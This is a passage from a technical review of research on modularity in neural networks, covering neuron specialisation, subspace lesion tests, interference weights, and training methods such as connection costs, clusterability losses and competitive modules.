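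When they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code instead, about 1 per cent of neurons passed the same threshold. Removing the 2 per cent of neurons most selective for one of the four raised the loss on it by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 nats (the usual unit of next-token loss) more than removing random neurons did. The average effect on the other three was close to zero.

Removing a subject's most selective neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points beyond the random baseline, compared with 3 to 8 for the other subjects. The result is therefore less clear-cut than Armstrong and colleagues suggest when they call the damage flat. The neuron groups for languages and code aren't fully self-contained either, since removing the code neurons lowered scores on mathematical word problems written in English by 16 to 24 points.

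Armstrong and colleagues argue that separate neurons form only where the training data use different tokens, as Chinese and English do. That doesn't easily explain the results of Han and colleagues, whose physical and social reasoning tasks are both in English. But the two studies use different methods. A neuron can be active on every subject yet determine the answer in only one, and average activity would not reveal this. Applying both methods to the same tasks would help settle whether differing tokens are necessary.

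### Modules spread across neurons

None of these methods would find the modules in the rotated network from the previous section, where every hidden neuron mixes x and y but the right rotation separates them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such modules with three kinds of map, each more flexible than the last.

A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each part is a set of whole neurons. An orthogonal map can also rotate the layer, so a part can be any set of perpendicular directions. A general linear map allows directions that are not perpendicular, with a limit on how unevenly it may stretch the space. This can matter when, for example, one neuron holds x + y and another holds y. Subtracting the second from the first gives x, and the second is already y, so a linear map can separate the variables. No rotation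 can do this, because the layer stores x and y in directions only 45 degrees apart.

For two chosen tasks, Saha and colleagues trained a map that splits a layer into three subspaces: one sufficient for each task, and a residual that holds everything else. They then ran the network with one subspace set to zero. Their test comes from the study of brain damage. A *double dissociation* occurs when damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. A one-way effect is weaker evidence, because one task may simply be more fragile than the other. Their score is

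double dissociation index = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop,

or zero if the result is negative.

One of their experiments shows how the index works. Ten recurrent networks, which process a sequence by feeding their state back in at each step, received noisy motion and colour signals, along with a cue indicating which of the two to report.

| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
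|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy here, so reducing each task to guesswork with no side effects would score only about 0.37. Only the general linear map separated the two functions in these networks, while permutations and rotations scored close to zero.

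The main comparison used recurrent networks that had each learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues examined two unrelated tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They compared networks that used the activation function softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) with networks that used tanh, which squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1.

| Parts allowed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
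|---|---|---|
| Sets of single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the two tasks depend on largely separate subspaces, but this modularity doesn't show up in individual neurons. Even a search for the best assignment of neurons to tasks scored just 0.08. The contrast between the columns fits the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, in which activations that can't be negative are one of the conditions for giving each variable its own neurons. Softplus meets this condition because its outputs are always positive, while tanh outputs can have either sign.

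Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible map could create a division that isn't really there. In the motion and colour networks, the trained maps scored 0.261 on average, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. Scores were also low, as expected, for tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The best score for these tasks was 0.05 in softplus networks and almost zero in tanh networks.

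The evidence for image and language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate an image's content from its artistic style, or a sentence's grammar from its meaning. To test the maps, they looked up an item's nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared the relevant property. In Swin-Base, an image model, neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share an image's style as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 with whole neurons. Language models showed a similar pattern, but none of the maps did much to separate style from content in ResNet image models.

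Retrieval shows that two kinds of information are separable, but not that the model uses them separately, because nobody removed the content subspace to see whether the model could still judge style. This matters because in the motion and colour networks, single directions predicted the strength of motion and of colour well, yet removing those directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues name tests of behaviour as the natural next step.

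### Weights that only raise the loss

Finding good units would not be enough to make a dense network's wiring readable, because the weights between the units can also be misleading. The toy models in the previous section contained interference weights, which are by-products of features sharing dimensions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found them in a trained transformer.

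Turner and colleagues' model has one layer and 2.9 million weights. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but it has only 256 residual channels, so the tokens' directions must overlap. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the direct effect of one unit on another, such as an input token on a possible next token, which they call a virtual weight. They calculated 331 million virtual weights, covering tokens, positions, attention heads and 4,096 features that a separate network had extracted from the MLP.

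The largest direct virtual weight from the input token "IN" to a next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage only because other paths in the model outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues therefore measured each weight's *effectiveness*, how much removing it changes the model's predictions, and its *helpfulness*, how much removing it raises the loss. A weight's size did not reliably predict either. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were useful and made sense, but those for a feature that responds to French word endings linked it to Arabic script and were useless or harmful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in a random sample the total harm was about 8 per cent of the total help.

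This is a problem for anyone who interprets a dense model by listing its strongest connections, because the list will include some that do nothing or cause harm and will leave out weaker ones that matter. It also weakens the case for measures such as the n-cut, which count every strong weight as a real interaction even when it doesn't matter on real data.

Deleting the least effective 70 per cent of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.38, and deleting 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 per cent is still about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of weights in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that their choice of units is the cause, and that the same model might look sparse with better units.

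### How the choice of units changes the answer

Whether an ordinary network looks modular can therefore depend on the units used to analyse it. The tanh network has two clear modules made of directions but none made of neurons. The large language models have neurons that specialise in reasoning about people or objects, while the smaller ones have no neurons devoted mainly to a single academic subject.

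The number of parts can also be the analyst's choice. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, into groups without specifying in advance which functions to look for. With 10 groups, one covers algorithmic programming, but with 20, that group splits into several narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. The group names come from language models' summaries of the text that most activates each group, so they describe what the neurons respond to, not what the model would be unable to do without them.

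The method of Saha and colleagues gives firmer evidence about function, but it needs labelled examples of two functions that someone has already thought of, so it separates those two functions rather than identifying all the parts of a network. Eleven tasks make 55 pairs, each of which could need its own map, and the maps might not fit together into one division of the network. It is not yet known whether the method extends beyond two functions. Even for two, the subspaces don't capture everything the tasks rely on. In the motion and colour networks, removing the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, and neither task's label explains what the residual does.

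## Training experiments that make connections costly

An ordinary dense network incurs no penalty for using another connection. Several groups have added such a penalty, or varied the task during training, to see whether modules form without anyone specifying their boundaries. The idea comes from biology, and the first tests used simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. In simulated evolution, a program creates a population of random networks, scores each one on a task, and fills the next generation with slightly mutated copies of the better ones.

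### Switching between related goals

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved small networks that looked at a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Certain patterns on each half counted as an object. When the goal was always to report whether both sides held an object, the evolved networks were not modular. When the goal kept alternating between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change at each switch. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later studied the idea in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and suggests how goals that share sub-problems can produce modular structure quickly and also speed up evolution.

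The result seems fragile. The failed replication mentioned earlier used the same retina task and tried many mutation rates, population sizes and ways of selecting parents, but the networks were non-modular whether or not the goal switched. This may be because repeatedly switching between the same two goals can favour a network finely adjusted to that switch, which need not be modular. However, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, did get modular networks by switching goals on this task, although the effect was weak when the switches were too far apart.

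There is very little evidence on goal switching with gradient descent. In one small, informal test, networks saw two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. Some networks always had to report x + y. Others had to report ax + by, where a and b changed every ten passes through the data, until the task returned to x + y at the end. If a network handles the digits separately, changing one digit should leave many of its activations unchanged. The average change, relative to the size of the activations, was about 0.55 with switching and 0.68 without. This difference is modest and comes from about four runs of each kind and an improvised measure. Some of the switching runs also failed to learn the task.

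There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that results from evolution carry over to gradient descent. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* describes simulations in which two matrices evolve so that their product matches a goal matrix. In the simplest modular goal, each output depends on one input. For such goals, evolution found modular matrices when mutations multiplied each entry by a random factor, but not when they added a random amount. The goal alone does not determine whether the matrices are modular because, as in the rotation example, inserting a rotation and its inverse between them leaves their product unchanged. Multiplying by 1.1 turns a weight of 1 into 1.1 and a weight of 0.01 into 0.011, so small weights stay small. Adding 0.1 turns the second weight into 0.11, so the network can lose zeros it might otherwise keep. Gradient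 descent adds a step to each weight, but the size of the step can depend on the other weights, so it follows neither rule exactly.

### Charging for connections

Clune and colleagues used the same retina task and evolutionary method but kept the goal fixed. They selected networks for accuracy alone in half of their runs, and for both accuracy and low connection cost in the other half. The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Accuracy still mattered more, because the cost affected selection only a quarter of the time.

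They measured structural modularity with a standard score, Q. An algorithm looks for the division into modules that makes this difference as large as possible:

Q = share of connections inside modules − share expected in a random network with the same number of connections.

In the four-neuron network where A connects only to B and C only to D, every connection is inside a pair. Random wiring would put half of the connections inside pairs, so Q is 0.5. The table shows results from 50 runs of each kind after 25,000 generations. The last two rows come from further experiments in which networks that had reached perfect accuracy on one goal had to adapt to the other.

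| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one neuron that solves each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The connection cost therefore produced modules, and the networks became slightly more accurate. Clune and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved because the networks had fewer connections to tune. A separate search found perfectly accurate networks at almost every combination of cost and modularity, which explains why selection for accuracy alone did not favor modular ones. The result was similar when the cost was the number of connections, and also when the researchers scattered the retina's inputs at random so that left and right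 were no longer physically apart.

Q measures wiring, though, and some of the increase was unrelated to the structure of the task. The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separable parts, reporting whether any four pixels were on, although Q stayed lower there than on the ordinary retina task. Even among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular, because a network with few connections is easier to divide into groups. The middle rows of the table give better evidence of a division of labour, and by that measure about half of the networks with a connection cost did not split the task into left and right.

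Clune and colleagues studied evolution, but they also cite a cautionary result about learning. In an earlier study of simulated networks, shorter connections were associated with more modularity under one learning algorithm but not under others.

### Putting neurons in space

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) brought a connection cost into gradient descent. Its method, brain-inspired modular training, starts from a difference between artificial networks and brains. The neurons in a layer of an artificial network have no location, so swapping two of them, together with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties. In a brain, longer connections require more resources.

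The first step of the method is to give every neuron a position. In the simplest version, each layer is a row, the rows are stacked one above another, and the neurons are evenly spaced along them. The length of a connection is then

length = A × horizontal distance + distance between rows.

The second step adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × sum over connections of (length × absolute weight).

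Biases carry a similar penalty, without the horizontal part. If A is zero, every connection has the same length and the penalty is ordinary L1. If A is larger, a long connection has to reduce the prediction error by more than a short one to be kept. The penalty's strength, λ, changes during training. For most of the small tasks, it was low for the first quarter of training, ten times higher for the middle half, and low again for the last quarter.

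The third step is to swap neurons, because gradient descent changes weights only a little at a time and can get stuck with long connections in place. Every few hundred training steps, the program picks the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer and checks whether exchanging each one with another neuron in the same layer would shorten its connections. Suppose input x sits one unit to the left of input y, with two hidden neurons directly above them and two outputs directly above those. If the left hidden neuron carries y and the right one carries x, all four connections run diagonally. With A = 2, rows 0.1 apart and all weights equal to 1, each connection has a length of 2.1 and the length penalty totals 8.4. Exchanging the hidden neurons makes every connection vertical and lowers the length penalty to 0.4. The swap doesn't change the function the network computes or the L1 penalty,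 which stays at 4.

A swap gathers connected neurons in one place, where a person can see them, and changes which connections are penalized most for the rest of training. It cannot make the wiring more modular by itself, because every neuron keeps its connections.

On small tasks, the resulting diagrams often matched the structure of the problem. One network had to compute two formulas that shared no inputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and it split into two parallel parts. Another had to compute three sums that drew on the same three squares, and one of its layers kept just three active neurons, one for each square. A third had to combine reorderings of four objects, of which there are 24. Its input layer kept nine active neurons, the number expected from the mathematics of reorderings, and one of them recorded whether a reordering was odd or even.

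The loss of accuracy was small in absolute terms. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. On the formula tasks, the error started very low and rose by between a quarter and a factor of eleven. On one formula where the two were compared directly, L1 alone gave a network that was fairly sparse but not modular, with a higher error than the full method gave.

This evidence is mostly visual. The diagrams include every weight and use thicker lines for larger ones, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark note that the networks look sparse because very thin lines are hard to see. Two parts that appear separate can still be connected by many small weights. Distance alone may also not be enough to produce modules. Béna and Goodman point out that two studies of networks laid out in space each had to add another technique before modules appeared.

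Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied the method to recurrent networks that learned a set of related cognitive tasks. Such networks often develop groups of neurons that are active in the same subtasks but not especially well connected to one another. With the distance penalty, neurons with similar functions were also close together and strongly connected, which is more informative than grouping by function or by connectivity alone.

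### Five rules in one network

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, October 2026) reports the most detailed test of how a penalty affects function. The network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and took two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, as input. For every input, it had to give five answers, each in its own block of outputs: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Neurons had no positions, and the penalty depended only on the sizes of the weights. Most comparisons used 30 networks trained from different random starts.

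After training, they set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much each of the five answers changed. For each rule, they then kept the quarter of the weights in each matrix that had the largest effect on that rule, except any with practically no effect, and set the rest to zero. When the full network had been trained with no penalty, this smaller network lost some accuracy on its own rule. With a strong L1 penalty, far fewer weights had more than a negligible effect, yet the smaller network was nearly as accurate as the full network on its own rule and less accurate on the others.

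To measure specialisation, Shi, Ouyang and Qian worked out how each weight's effect is divided among the five rules. If the shares are p₁ to p₅, the weight's score is

(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 1/5) ÷ (1 − 1/5).

A weight that affects only one rule scores 1, a weight that affects two equally scores 0.375, and a weight that affects all five equally scores 0. A matrix's modularity score is the average of its weights' scores, with more influential weights counting for more. If a weight is not among those kept for a rule, its effect on that rule is treated as zero. This removes small effects and so raises the scores somewhat.

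Without a penalty, the median scores for the three hidden-layer matrices, from first to last, were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277. A weak L1 penalty raised the second to 0.440 and the third to 0.481. With a penalty five times stronger, the third matrix's score reached 0.883, about what one would get if every weight had 95 per cent of its effect on a single rule. Doubling that penalty gave 0.874, so the effect had levelled off. Specialisation in the third matrix built up gradually. With the penalty that gave 0.883, its score was 0.516 after a fifth of the training.

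The first matrix remained largely shared at every penalty strength. Shi, Ouyang and Qian suggest that early weights compute intermediate results that several rules need, and that a penalty can separate functions only once later layers have made them distinct. The layout of the outputs probably contributes too, because each rule has its own block of outputs, so a weight near the end can easily affect only one rule.

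The form of the penalty also mattered. The researchers compared penalties on the absolute weight raised to the power 0.5, 1 (L1) and 2 (L2). The first two gave small, specialised sets of weights. L2 left larger sets that preserved their own rule less well, and gave lower scores in the later matrices. This agrees with the argument that L1 favours separated solutions while L2 is neutral. But all three penalties used the same multiplier, so before multiplying, the penalties on a weight of 0.1 were 0.32, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. L2 was therefore by far the weakest penalty on small weights, and a stronger L2 penalty might have given results closer to those of the other two.

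The result also seems to conflict with Filan and colleagues' finding that L1 networks were harder to divide into clusters than their shuffled copies, because the two studies measured different things. Filan and colleagues tested whether strong connections stay inside groups of neurons, while Shi, Ouyang and Qian tested whether individual weights serve only one rule. If every neuron in a layer had one incoming weight for addition and another for multiplication, the weights would be perfectly specialised but the neurons would form no groups.

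These tests show that a set of weights is sufficient for its rule, but not that it is necessary. The separation in accuracy was also modest where the study gives figures. In some runs, one rule counted five times as much as the others in the loss. When that rule was ab or a(a + b), each set of weights was only 16 to 19 percentage points better on its own rule than on the other four, relative to the full network. The gap was much smaller when that rule was a² or b². Accuracy is the share of output digits that are correct, and many can be guessed correctly, so the gap could not have come near 100 points.

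A further experiment tested whether the parts could work outside their original setting. The researchers built the fifth rule, a(a + b), from the weights for the other rules. Since a(a + b) equals a² + ab, they could do this in two ways. In one version, the addition part computed a + b, and they passed the result to the multiplication part along with a. In the other, the squaring and multiplication parts ran side by side, and the addition part combined their answers. With the stronger L1 penalties, both versions were at least as accurate on the fifth rule as the full network, without retraining. The parts therefore carry out reusable operations. Parts trained without a penalty could also be recombined, but each was much larger. Because the researchers joined the parts by hand, the experiment doesn't show whether the trained network itself uses its adder to compute a(a + b). In the study by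 Csordás and colleagues, a network that needed addition twice learned it separately each time.

The same pattern appeared with logical rules, pictures of digits, and in a very small transformer. In every case, though, the researchers chose the weights by measuring their effect on outputs already labelled by rule. Shi, Ouyang and Qian call this a limitation, and leave open whether anyone could find comparable parts when tasks are implicit, as in ordinary text.

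### Many tasks and few neurons

A shortage of neurons can have some of the same effect as a penalty on connections. In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) trained recurrent networks on up to 20 cognitive tasks, such as making decisions and holding information in memory, and calculated the modularity score Q from the absolute values of the networks' weights. In networks of 64 or 32 neurons, the number of tasks made no clear difference to modularity. In networks of 25 or 16 neurons, which had difficulty learning all the tasks, more tasks led to higher modularity.

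This need not contradict the theory of superposition, in which a shortage of neurons leads to sharing, because Q shows only that the neurons form groups, not that each group belongs to one task. Wu and Gu suggest that the groups let the network reuse a small number of circuits across tasks, which would also be a form of sharing.

They also compared two ways of making a sparse network. Some networks of 84 neurons had 800 connections from the start, about 11 per cent of those possible. Others began with none and gained ten every 500 batches of training until they also had 800. The networks that grew were more modular, whether the program placed new connections at random, favoured short ones, or mixed the two rules. Both kinds ended with the same number of connections, so the order in which the connections appeared must have made the difference.

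*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by varying the order of the tasks. Networks that learned several tasks were more modular than networks that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Networks that learned the tasks one after another were the most modular, and they kept performing well when the researchers removed some of their connections. The networks trained on many tasks also resembled biological brains more closely than networks shaped only by spatial constraints did, both in the lengths of their connections and in how those connections clustered.

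The small networks give only weak evidence that large language models, which learn a very large number of tasks, would be modular for the same reason. The effect disappeared at 32 neurons, where the network had enough capacity. It is hard to say whether a large model has too little capacity for its tasks without knowing how many it is learning.

### Tasks with known parts

These experiments all used small networks. The one that learned five rules had about 195,000 weights, and most of the others had far fewer. The tasks also had parts that the experimenters knew beforehand, such as two halves of a retina, two unrelated formulas or five rules. Researchers could therefore easily check whether a network had divided the task correctly, but they could recognise success mainly by finding the division they had built into the task.

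One of the tasks that Liu, Gan and Tegmark studied had no such split. The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. With the distance penalty, it unexpectedly formed three parallel modules. In two of them, the 59 numbers lay around a circle, which suits arithmetic that wraps around, and in the third they formed a shape like a bow tie. Removing one module lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the module.

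Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to a majority vote that corrects errors. But if each module usually had the right answer, removing one would barely lower accuracy, because the other two would normally still agree on the right answer. It seems more likely that each module narrows down the answer and the network adds up their evidence. The three modules are easy to see in the diagram and can be studied separately, but none of them corresponds to a labelled task of its own. A mask trained to find the weights for this task would have returned all three as a single part.

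## Training experiments that set the boundaries of modules in advance

The networks in the previous section could divide anywhere, so researchers had to look for modules after training. Researchers can also define the groups first and train the network to keep them separate. Structural modularity is then easy to measure because the boundaries are known, but getting the groups to perform distinct functions is harder.

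### Penalising weights between groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, proposed a simple measure of how well a network keeps to its boundaries. They took two neighbouring layers, divided each into k groups, and paired every group in one layer with a group in the next. Their measure, *clusterability*, is the share of squared weight inside the pairs:

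C = sum of squared weights inside pairs ÷ sum of all squared weights.

C is 1 if no weight crosses a boundary, and about 1/k for equal groups drawn at random.

Golechha and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as ships and frogs, and used a version of spectral clustering to look for good groups. With two groups, C was 0.6, little better than the 0.5 for random groups.

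They then trained networks to raise C directly, using

total loss = prediction error − λ × C,

with C added up over all the layers they wanted to divide. They assigned neurons to groups arbitrarily, because groups found by clustering gave no lasting advantage.

Raising C was easy. A one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, while every part of it became completely clusterable. It seemed to use the same algorithm that others had found in ordinary networks trained on this task. Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models. In Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, C for four groups rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the data. In GPT-2 small, they raised C in one MLP matrix at a time until performance began to suffer. Except in the first layer, the matrices that read from the residual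 stream could become more modular than those that write to it.

A high C can still leave substantial connections between groups, because C squares the weights and so gives small ones little influence. If two layers of 64 neurons are each split into four equal groups, and every weight between groups is a tenth as large as those within them, C is 0.97. Yet 3,072 of the 4,096 weights connect different groups, and together they make up 23 per cent of the total absolute weight. In the language models, the loss covered only MLP matrices, so attention heads could also carry information between groups.

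### Whether the groups had different jobs

The method first appeared in a 2024 workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, in which Golechha, Cope and Schoots reported that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. They withdrew the paper in July 2025, explaining that some of their interpretations were incorrect and that the technique did not scale well.

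A version from February 2025 still claimed that the groups specialise. Golechha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by switching on one of four groups at a time, with the others set to zero, and then switching off one group at a time. One group could recognise trucks by itself, and the network could not recognise them without it. The final version, retitled *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, still reported smaller circuits but found no more task specialisation than in ordinary models.

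The February version gives the accuracy on each class for the groups in the modular image network, but not for equally arbitrary groups in an ordinary one. Without that comparison, a difference between classes does not show that the training caused it, because any quarter of a layer's neurons is likely to matter more for some classes than for others. The later version compares modular and ordinary language models on groups of related chemistry questions, and extends the tests to a Gemma model with about a billion parameters.

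The February version did include such a comparison for GPT-2, but explained the result in two opposite ways. Golechha and colleagues took predictions that the full model got right and tested each of the four groups with the other three turned off. The caption of their chart says the bars show how many groups each prediction needs, but the appendix, which sets out the procedure, says they show how many groups fail when left alone. If the appendix is right, every group failed alone on about 30 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions, compared with about 1 per cent of the modular model's. However, on many of the modular model's predictions only one group failed, so any of the other three was enough. The modular model's groups would then be more self-sufficient, but in a way that is closer to redundancy than to a division of labour.

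The finding about circuit size still holds. Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that were unnecessary for a given class and counted the parameters left. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had 61 per cent more parameters on average than those in the modular one. This difference can arise without the groups specialising. With four groups, three quarters of the possible connections between two layers cross a boundary, and training has already made those weights small, so a pruning program can probably discard them for every class.

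### How little the groups can share

The clusterability loss reduces the connections between groups but does not control how much information they exchange. Béna and Goodman studied this exchange in small recurrent networks. They built two modules of 25 neurons, with dense connections inside each, and gave each module a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were even or both were odd, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each module only has to recognise its own digit and send the other module one bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

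They fixed the share of possible connections between the modules, p, before training. With two equal modules, the structural modularity score from the previous section is

Q = (1 − p) ÷ (2(1 + p)),

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are no connections between them. Networks with Q above 0.4 count as very modular, yet these modules were only weakly specialised. At Q = 0.4, p is 0.11, so about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction remain. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. The first version of the study, from 2021, drew the same conclusion, that specialisation appeared "only at extreme levels of sparsity".

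Three measures of specialisation agreed on this. They test how well a digit can be read from a module's activity, how much is lost without that module, and how the activity changes when one digit stays fixed. All three concern the information a module holds, so a module could look unspecialised because it receives information about the other digit, even if it makes little use of it.

The effect of limiting resources depended on the design. The number of connections between modules mattered most when each module saw only its own digit, while module size mattered most when both modules saw both digits. In the second case, the modules specialised once a single module was too small to recognise both digits. The data also had to be separable. If the two digits were usually the same, knowing one usually revealed the other, and the modules did not specialise even when resources were scarce.

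Specialisation also changed while a network was running. In one experiment, the digits emerged from noise at random times. Both modules began to represent the first digit while it was the only one visible. Once the second appeared, each module came to represent mainly its own digit, but this specialisation then faded if there were many connections between the modules. A single score for a trained network would not show these changes.

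### Penalising shared information

If modules fail to specialise because they share too much information, another remedy is to penalise the sharing. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) penalised the *mutual information* between modules, which measures how much knowing one module's activity reduces uncertainty about another's. It is zero if the two are independent.

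Mutual information is hard to calculate for many neurons at once, so a second network learns to estimate it. This estimator receives pairs of activity patterns, one from each group. Some pairs come from the same moment, and others are shuffled across moments. The better the estimator can distinguish the two kinds of pairs, the more information the groups share. Training alternates between the estimator and the main network, which learns to do its task while keeping the estimate low.

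In one task, a network of 40 neurons, split into two equal groups, had to remember two on-off values. Each value changed only when a pulse arrived on its own input. All 20 networks trained with the information penalty learned the task, as did 20 trained without it. The penalty made the groups' activity much more distinct. A score for how differently the groups correlated with the two outputs averaged 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it.

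The wiring became clearly modular in only ten of the 20 networks. The other ten had a Q below 0.1, and Tomoda and colleagues describe them as functionally specialised but not structurally separate. In the failed run they show in detail, however, one group handled both memories and the other did almost nothing except respond to noise. An inactive group shares no information with an active one, so the network satisfied the penalty without dividing the memories between the groups.

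In the successful runs, the groups' activity separated within about 300 training steps, and the wiring separated more slowly. In another task, in which the network had to separate two mixed signals, an L2 penalty on the weights made the wiring more modular. Q for the wiring averaged 0.088 with the penalty and 0.013 without it, while the activity was about equally modular in both cases. An L2 penalty does not necessarily favour separation by itself, but here the information penalty had already discouraged mixing, so many weights between the groups were probably of little use, and L2 could shrink them without hurting task performance much.

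### Making groups compete for inputs

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) presents a method called Sparse Competitive Modules, which divides a layer into groups of neurons. For each input, the method keeps the group with the longest activation vector and sets the other groups' activations to zero. Only the winning group's neurons in that layer learn from the prediction error on that input. The method places no penalty on weights between groups.

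Left alone, this process can collapse. A group that wins slightly more often gets more training, becomes stronger and may end up winning every input. The routing loss therefore has two terms, both based on entropy, which measures how evenly something is spread. The program converts the groups' activation lengths into probabilities for each input and calculates

routing loss = average entropy of each input's probabilities − entropy of the average probabilities.

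Lowering the first term encourages a clear winner for each input, and raising the entropy in the second spreads the inputs over all the groups. With four groups, the highest possible entropy is ln 4, or 1.39:

| What the layer does | Entropy per input | Entropy of the average | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input favours all four groups equally | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Every input goes to the same group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
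| Every input has one clear winner, and each group wins a quarter | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

Neither term uses the class labels, though the ordinary prediction loss does. Rossigneux and Haroun tested the method on photographs from 100 classes, using a small convolutional network with three fully connected hidden layers, the second of which was divided into four groups. Its accuracy was 57.8 per cent, compared with 58.8 for an ordinary network and 57.7 for one trained with the clusterability loss. The mutual information between an image's class and its winning group was 0.65, just under half the maximum. It was 0.04 in the ordinary network and 0.05 with the clusterability loss. Related classes, such as different vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

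These figures come from a version in which the groups also compete for neurons, so widening one leaves fewer for the others. With fixed groups of equal size, accuracy was similar but the groups were less informative about the class.

As a control, Rossigneux and Haroun trained networks with the same routing loss but left all the groups on. The preferred group was still related to the image's class, but it had come to rely on the other groups and often could not do the task when they were switched off at test time. Training with only one group active forced each group to work without the others.

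Removing groups gave more mixed results. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won it most often, then removed each group in turn. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for one network of each kind.

| Layer and training | Classes assigned to the group | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
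| Second layer, clusterability loss | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Second layer, competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third layer, ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Third layer, clusterability loss | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Third layer, competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.1 |

In the second layer, competition produced almost the same difference as ordinary training did with arbitrary groups. The early results on clusterability lacked a baseline like this ordinary network. It shows a difference partly because the test assigns each class to its most active group, and removing that group is likely to hurt that class most. In the third layer, competition had a clear effect.

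The clusterability loss also produced larger gaps than ordinary training, which is evidence against the conclusion that it adds no specialisation. But the division was very uneven, with one group in the third layer the most active for 86 of the 100 classes. The comparison is inconclusive because it used only one network of each kind.

Competition worked better in later layers than in the first, where sending each image to a single group lowered accuracy. Similarly, Shi, Ouyang and Qian found that L1 penalties left the weights in early layers largely shared. Rossigneux and Haroun have applied competition only to image classifiers, and to at most three layers of each, so it is unclear whether competition could divide a whole language model.

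### Experts in large language models

Mixture-of-experts models apply this approach at large scale, except that a trained router chooses the groups. In Rossigneux and Haroun's small image networks, a trained router was as accurate as their method with four groups but almost six points less accurate with 16.

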